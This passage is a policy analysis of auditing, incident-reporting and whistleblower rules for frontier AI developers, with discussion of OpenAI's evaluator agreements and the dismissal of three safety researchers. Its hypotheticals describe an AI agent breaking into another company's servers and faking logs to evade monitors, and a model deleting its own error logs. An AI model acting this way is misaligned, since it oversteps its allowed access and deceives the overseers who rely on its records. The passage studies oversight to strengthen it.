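| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers have a yearly audit, publish frameworks and report incidents | Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
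| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers and incident reports across the United States | A bill in Congress, under revision |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to very few companies. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

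### Who has to let an outsider in

Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main section, including whether they follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The lead auditor signs a report that states whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

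This is a real audit, but the company writes many of the criteria. The Act lists the subjects a plan must cover, such as danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally, but it lets the company set the thresholds. A developer with a high threshold and a poor test could follow its plan and pass. An earlier Senate version from the Illinois General Assembly also sets penalties for a company that breaks its own plan, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The penalties are small. A first violation carries up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that must be audited, and later ones carry up to $3 million.

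Europe relies on a mixture of law and voluntary commitments. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing, so the law doesn't by itself require developers to use outside evaluators.

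The commitment to outside evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can propose another way of doing so.

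Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a reference model that already counts as safe. A company's most capable new model would rarely qualify, because the comparison depends partly on the new model being no more capable than the reference model. A company can also skip the outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

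The exception for a failed search is understandable, because there are so few evaluators. But a company could also fail to find one because it offered bad terms. The Code's requirement of adequate access, information and time should limit this, though the Commission would have to judge whether the offer was reasonable.

The Code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. Companies must give a suitable number of these evaluators free access, including to the model's chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against an evaluator who tests responsibly and publishes the results. They may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Apollo and METR would probably welcome such a deadline in their own agreements. But these protections apply only to models already on the market, so they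 would not help an evaluator who wants to publish something from the records of a training run.

California's SB 53 is much weaker on outside examination. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore describes the Illinois law as a move from companies reporting on their own compliance to independent verification.

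### Who may do the examining

In Illinois the developer still chooses its auditor and may pay for the audit, but it can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire, because Anthropic has invested in it. It is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, because the two have a joint business group and the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A court would have to decide whether the group counts.

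The auditor must also have experience with specialists in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". No such standards exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to adapt rules from other fields.

California's two new laws are meant to organise the profession. CNBC reports that one creates what the state calls a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Both could make it easier to find an auditor and to notice one with a bad record, but neither the framework nor the register requires a developer to hire anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that he would prefer the federal government to require the assessments.

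The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the July version, according to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would continually assess the largest developers and judge whether the developers' plans adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This is a better test than the one in Illinois, because a verifier could fail a company that had followed a bad plan.

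Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped draft the bill, favours having verifiers compete for business under a government that can revoke their licences. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The worry is sensible, but the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to stop them. Gujarat's pollution auditors could also lose their certificates, yet many filed false reports. A federal licensing office would probably also need to assign verifiers to companies and have a second team repeat some of their work.

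The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

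The July version would override state laws that impose new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, so it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

### Officials who can look for themselves

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from its developer. It can do so when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge its compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

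The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, as long as they are independent of any AI developer. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

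This power is closer to bank supervision than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has agreed to, because the developer doesn't choose the examiner or the timing. But it only allows investigations when there is a reason for one, and it doesn't place an examiner permanently inside a company. It may also not reach models that a company uses only internally, since the Act mainly covers models on the European market.

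American officials have less access. Under SB 315, the company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, after redacting it to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety. It must also describe what it cut and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The Act gives officials access only "with redactions", so the auditor would see more than the attorney general, who enforces the law. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) instead describes companies sharing the full reports with the state.

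The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants officials to have milder powers they could use earlier, which seems right, because an official whose only tool is an emergency order may hesitate to use it until the evidence is overwhelming.

A state without such powers can go to court. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was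 singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand documents and question staff under oath. This may reveal more than any evaluator has seen, but it would happen months after the attack, while both sides prepare for a trial.

### What the companies signed at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page statement that Donald Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an outsider check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

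The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitment to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak monitor would pass if it worked as designed. The companies also made no promise about what the evaluator may see or publish.

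The best part is probably the board committee, which is to receive reports from outside evaluators as well as from the company's own teams. If a manager ignored an evaluator's warnings, the evaluator could then take them to the committee.

Nobody can enforce the Accord directly, because it isn't a law and sets no penalty for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted, however, that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

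A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Bonta's lawsuit claims, among other things, that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, prosecutors might try it against a company that signed the Accord but never brought in an evaluator. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

Companies have already used the Accord to reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the promised controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. According to ITPro, OpenAI said in November that its assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire supported its commitments under the Accord. The Accord doesn't distinguish auditors from other evaluators, so its wording can cover even Goodfire's advisory work.

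### An evaluator finds a break-in

Suppose an embedded evaluator is reading a large developer's logs on Monday 1 March 2027. She finds that an AI agent running a released model for ordinary internal work has broken into another company's servers and faked log entries to hide the break-in from the developer's monitors. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. She tells the developer in writing at noon.

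If the incident qualifies under each set of rules, these are the deadlines.

| Rules | Who must report, and to whom | How soon | The evaluator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (6 March) | No duty |
| California SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (16 March) | No duty, but may report as a member of the public |
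| New York RAISE Act | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours (noon on 4 March) | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours (noon on 4 March) | No duty, but may report as a member of the public |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The developer, to a federal Under Secretary | 15 days in the June draft | The reporting duty falls on developers |
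| White House Accord | Nobody | No deadline | Can report to the board's committee |

California and Illinois have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The June draft of the federal bill had the same limit, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

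The duty to report incidents in Illinois appears to begin with the rest of the Act in January 2027, because the reporting clause, unlike those on audits and safety plans, doesn't set a 2028 start date. National Law Review, however, gives 2028 as the start of reporting.

A harder question is whether the break-in counts as a "critical safety incident" at all. California and Illinois use the same four categories. Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The faked logs seem to fit, but the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company makes that judgment first, and it won't report the break-in if it decides that one small incident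 doesn't meet that standard.

The state laws would exclude the deception if it had happened during a test designed to elicit it. If the agent had been running on an internal research model that the company never meant to release, like most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, the European rules might not apply, though the state laws still could.

Freedman and Hadfield complain that disclosure is voluntary. A legal duty to report incidents partly addresses this, but it works only if somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic's staff at first did not. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An evaluator who finds an incident and reports it to the developer in writing starts that period, and makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know.

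But the evaluator has no duty to go further if the developer disagrees with her. She could use the public reporting channel in California or Illinois, though her contract may forbid her from revealing confidential information, and the Illinois protection for whistleblowers covers employees. By contrast, American securities law requires a financial auditor who finds a serious illegal act to tell the regulator if the client's board neither deals with it nor reports it.

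A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, one that gives the developer the first chance to report. Until a legislature passes one, developers could sign contracts that let evaluators report through the official channels. Developers would risk little by doing this in Illinois, which exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

### Whether a legal duty ends equality

Supporters of partnership can fairly say that a law changes how engineers talk with outside evaluators. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, an engineer's doubts about whether it followed the plan may become evidence. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests, which protects the company from journalists and rivals but not from the attorney general.

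The objection would be stronger if evaluators and developers were equals now. When Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their pilot, Apollo could complain in public and ask for more. An Illinois auditor in the same position would have a legal right to the material she reasonably needed. If the company refused, she could describe the refusal in a report that the company has to publish, and the company might face a penalty for not having a proper audit.

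The law also benefits developers. SB 315 lets them make auditors work on the premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. It doesn't penalise reasonable, good-faith statements about risk. Their large competitors have to pay for an audit too, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". These benefits may be the reason, though a less flattering explanation is that the law is easy for companies to accept because it checks them mostly against their own plans.

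On balance, a legal duty rules out partnership in the audit itself but not in other work. American nuclear operators review each other's plants in confidence while government inspectors work at the same sites. Likewise, METR could work as a company's partner, testing its monitoring systems by attacking them, while another organisation carried out the Illinois audit.

Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, but the developer can replace a firm that writes a harsh report, which puts pressure on auditors to be lenient. The Illinois legislature could reduce this pressure by making appointments last several years and requiring a company to tell the state why it ended one early.

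## Whether internal staff and outside reviewers can work as equals

A law or contract can entitle an evaluator to records, but an employee of the developer usually has to suggest which of millions of records to open. That employee may risk their job by speaking, while the evaluator risks losing access. Whether the two can work as equals depends on their access to information, their say over the questions, their safety from reprisal and their influence on decisions. They can be equal in some of these respects and unequal in others.

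### Checking the four parts

*Equal information* means that the evaluator can find out whatever a member of the internal safety team can. One test is to take twenty documents that somebody on the team opened last month and count how many the evaluator can open.

To check for an *equal say over the questions*, both sides could publish the questions each proposed, including those the other refused.

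*Equal safety from reprisal* means that neither side's staff suffer for an honest conversation or an unwelcome finding. A developer can dismiss an employee, and it can sue an evaluator or end their access. Contracts show what protection people have on paper, but what happened to the people who brought bad news is more informative.

Outside evaluators have *equal influence* over decisions to train or release a model if the people who decide must wait for the evaluators' findings and respond to them, as they would with findings from their own safety staff.

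Giving outside evaluators as much influence as the internal safety staff may not achieve much. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, so an evaluator and a safety researcher could both advise against a release and be overruled. Apollo Research wrote in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

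Anthropic's risk staff may know about a model's architecture, which METR's team can't examine. But METR can publish a judgment that Anthropic dislikes, while an employee generally needs the company's permission to publish internal findings.

| | Partnership between equals | Audit | Advisory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Equal, if both sides open their evidence | The auditor has a right to what the opinion needs, which may be more than most employees see | Whatever the developer shares |
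| Say over the questions | Equal, by agreement | The auditor decides how to test the claims | The adviser can only suggest |
| Safety from reprisal | Depends on a fixed term and on promises to both sides' staff | Good for the auditor if the developer can't easily replace them, but employees need separate protection | Poor, since the developer needn't ask again |
| Influence on training or release | Equal only if the developer shares the decision | Strong only if a law or contract makes the decision depend on the opinion | Depends on persuading the developer |

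Partnership could offer all four parts, but the developer would have to share control of its releases, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to that. An audit doesn't need full equality, but the auditor does need secure access and enough independence to write an adverse opinion about people they see every day.

### What employees may tell METR and Apollo

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This excludes material that is off limits to METR, such as model architecture.

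OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has the opposite default. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, UA.News reports. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

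An attestation is useful because an engineer may misremember a result, or repeat a rumour about a project she never worked on. It also makes the company answerable for the statement. Financial auditors similarly obtain written statements from a client's managers, though they can't use these in place of other evidence. If the managers refuse, the auditors can't give an unqualified opinion.

Apollo's milder remedy is to say publicly that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. But by asking for an attestation, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what an employee has disclosed. If only three people knew it, OpenAI can probably guess who spoke.

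Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She mocked the idea of an "employee" who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers". Access to internal messages matters because staff use them to argue about a result before anyone has decided how to present it, while in interviews they mostly answer the questions the evaluator thought to ask.

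OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can use a set process to get statements about what they have learned informally. ITPro reported that OpenAI's announcement had also promised discussions with the researchers and engineers "responsible for the work".

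The list can grow, and the engineers responsible are often the right people to ask. But OpenAI still learns who is talking, and a list the company wrote may leave out someone who disagreed with a decision and moved to another team. Von Arx's complaint about Slack is fair, though full access would expose employees' personal matters and unrelated secrets. OpenAI could instead let assessors search the channels of the teams they are assessing.

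### An engineer with a worrying result

Suppose an engineer notices that a model began deleting its own error logs after a change to its rewards, and that her team continued the training run anyway. She isn't on any approved list, but at lunch she starts to tell an evaluator about it.

At Anthropic, she could describe the result to METR much as she would to a colleague, but she would have to leave out anything in the excluded categories. If she suspected that a new architecture had caused the behaviour, she could describe the behaviour but not its suspected cause. METR could then look for the run in Anthropic's systems and question other staff. If the records supported her account, METR could publish the finding, subject only to narrow redactions.

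At OpenAI, Apollo's evaluator would have to interrupt her and contact the company, which would then know that she had approached Apollo. Several things could happen next:

- OpenAI lets them talk and attests to what she said. Apollo can publish it, subject to redactions.
- OpenAI lets them talk but declines to attest. Apollo can still publish if it proves the point from training records, provided the run falls within the agreed models and dates. Otherwise it can report the refusal but not what the engineer told it.
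- OpenAI doesn't let them talk. Apollo has only a hint. It can ask for the records of all recent reward changes, and its report can list any question it couldn't assess.

The published terms limit what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees. They don't appear to stop it from using what it hears as a lead, so even a brief remark at lunch might help. But an engineer may never start a conversation if she knows her employer will hear about it.

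At OpenAI, she would have the advantage of knowing the rule. If she waited for approval, nobody could easily accuse her of leaking. Anthropic's encouragement gives her more freedom but less certainty. Whether a detail of training counts as "architecture" is sometimes a matter of opinion, and if her manager later disagreed with her, she would want more than encouragement to rely on.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

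Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni also worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

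*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, gave their account of what each had done.

They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, while the company was still developing its rules for the investigation. He needed close communication with METR to build trust. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

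Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

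Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She wrote that she later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access. Financial Express reports that, according to Wang, OpenAI cited her access to this inbox as the reason for her dismissal.

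All three denied being the source of The Information's report on new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

OpenAI disagrees. It first said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal, that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, that the company had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They gave no details of the further breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

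The most important facts are unsettled. OpenAI's statements don't identify the information, who received it, or which policy each person broke. They also don't establish whether the three had a chance to answer the allegation about a further breach. In its headline, the Hindustan Times attributed the dismissals to chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Depending on what they contained, those chats could have been a serious leak or just a way for people at several companies to arrange a meeting.

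### Unclear rules and unknown motives

The dismissals are decent evidence that OpenAI's rules for working with outsiders were unclear. OpenAI called its policies on sensitive information clear, but they may have clearly banned sharing secrets and still left employees unsure what they could tell an investigator whom the company had invited to study secret records. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations. In a staff memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, which suggests that OpenAI also thought its existing rules needed explaining.

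OpenAI's motive is much harder to judge. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The timing and the lack of a written reason fit that explanation, if his account is right. Mowshowitz also points to OpenAI's history, including the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

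But OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism from these employees. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the pace of AI development. Open dissent alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the three dismissals. Motives can also be mixed, since a manager may treat a real breach more harshly when the person responsible has been a nuisance.

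The best evidence would be a comparison with other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if it had only warned them, and much stronger if it had dismissed even those who had never criticised the company. A reviewer who doesn't report to the managers involved could make this comparison without publishing anybody's personnel file.

Employees may become more guarded whatever the motive was, though nobody has measured how many have stopped talking to outside reviewers. The METR contact lost his job, and he says OpenAI told him the reason was his conversations with METR. An engineer deciding whether to mention a worrying result will remember that, even if OpenAI had good reasons it couldn't publish.

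The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI didn't end the work, as it included METR in its November agreements. The worry about access looks better founded, because Korbak wrote after the announcement that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise".

### Who whistleblower laws protect

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for stronger whistleblower protections. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that they wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and an end to agreements that stopped former staff from criticising their employer. They also asked for the anonymous process to include a suitable independent organisation, which could have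 been an evaluator.

California law gives internal staff some protection when they report problems. Its general whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken a law and report it to a public agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Many dangerous things an AI developer could do are legal, so SB 53 added protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

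SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, somebody with authority over them, or another such employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a private evaluator.

The engineer in the example may therefore have no protection under SB 53, because she trains models and may have no formal responsibility for risk. If her job did qualify, the Act would protect her when she told her manager but not when she told METR or Apollo. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR would help her argue that she had done nothing wrong, but it wouldn't legally protect her from dismissal. The Act also requires large developers to give qualifying employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update anyone who uses it at least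 monthly.

Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI could count as protected reports under SB 53 if he reasonably believed they concerned a danger of this kind. His conversations with METR would probably not count, even though talking to METR was part of his job. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons, which could include a serious breach of policy.

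Evaluators have less protection. An early version of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version, like the Illinois law, covers only employees. Federal trade-secrets law helps evaluators a little, because it lets anyone give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This can protect an evaluator from liability under trade-secrets law, but it doesn't apply to a danger that breaks no law, and the developer could still end the evaluator's access.

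Financial auditors have stronger whistleblower protection than outside AI evaluators. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections cover employees of a public company's private contractors. An accountant can therefore take legal action against her own firm if it punishes her for reporting a client's fraud. A comparable rule for AI would protect a METR researcher if METR tried to silence her to keep its access to Anthropic.

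European law covers more people: the EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and their staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Reports normally go to the company or the authorities, but the directive lets a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel. A developer could in principle appoint an evaluator to do this, and employees who reported breaches through that channel would be legally protected. This would help few of the people discussed here, since most of them work in California.

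### Contact rules, private interviews and a named channel

The simplest remedy is written rules on contact, which Korbak and colleagues requested. The rules should list what employees may never share and let employees discuss everything else within the evaluator's scope. They should also be dated, so that nobody judges a conversation by a policy written after it. Mowshowitz thought such rules would be an important early test of OpenAI.

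Written rules can still be restrictive, however. Apollo's agreement states fairly clearly who may talk to whom, but it gives employees less freedom than Anthropic's vaguer encouragement does. The most useful clause would be a promise not to punish an employee for a good-faith mistake. OpenAI has already described this as its practice, so it would give up little by adding it to the rules.

METR's proposal for private interviews would do more to reduce employees' fear of speaking up. The developer would know that interviews were taking place but not what each person said. It might still guess who had raised a problem if the evaluator spoke to only two people. If Apollo interviewed forty people and chose most of them at random from the relevant teams, the engineer with the worrying result would be much harder to identify.

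If Apollo asked OpenAI to attest to one odd detail from a private interview, the request could reveal which employee had mentioned it. To avoid this, Apollo could first look for the same fact in the records, or include its question in a long list covering every recent reward change. Developers would worry that an employee might reveal a secret excluded from the review during a private interview. They could give employees a short briefing beforehand and require evaluators to keep anything that slipped out confidential.

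When the rules don't settle a case, it would help if the developer had appointed someone outside the employee's reporting line to answer, in writing and within perhaps two working days, whether the employee may discuss a subject with an evaluator. An employee who followed the answer would be safe even if managers later thought it was wrong. If Korbak had had such answers from the summer, he and OpenAI could at least agree on what he had permission to discuss. In California, the appointee should also have authority to investigate safety problems, because SB 53 could then protect an eligible employee's report to them.

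Since the 1970s, American aviation has protected people who report their own mistakes. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

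An AI developer could make a similar promise to employees who accidentally open or share something they shouldn't have, provided they report it within a few days. Wang says she reported the email within minutes, so the promise would probably have protected her unless OpenAI had other grounds for dismissing her.
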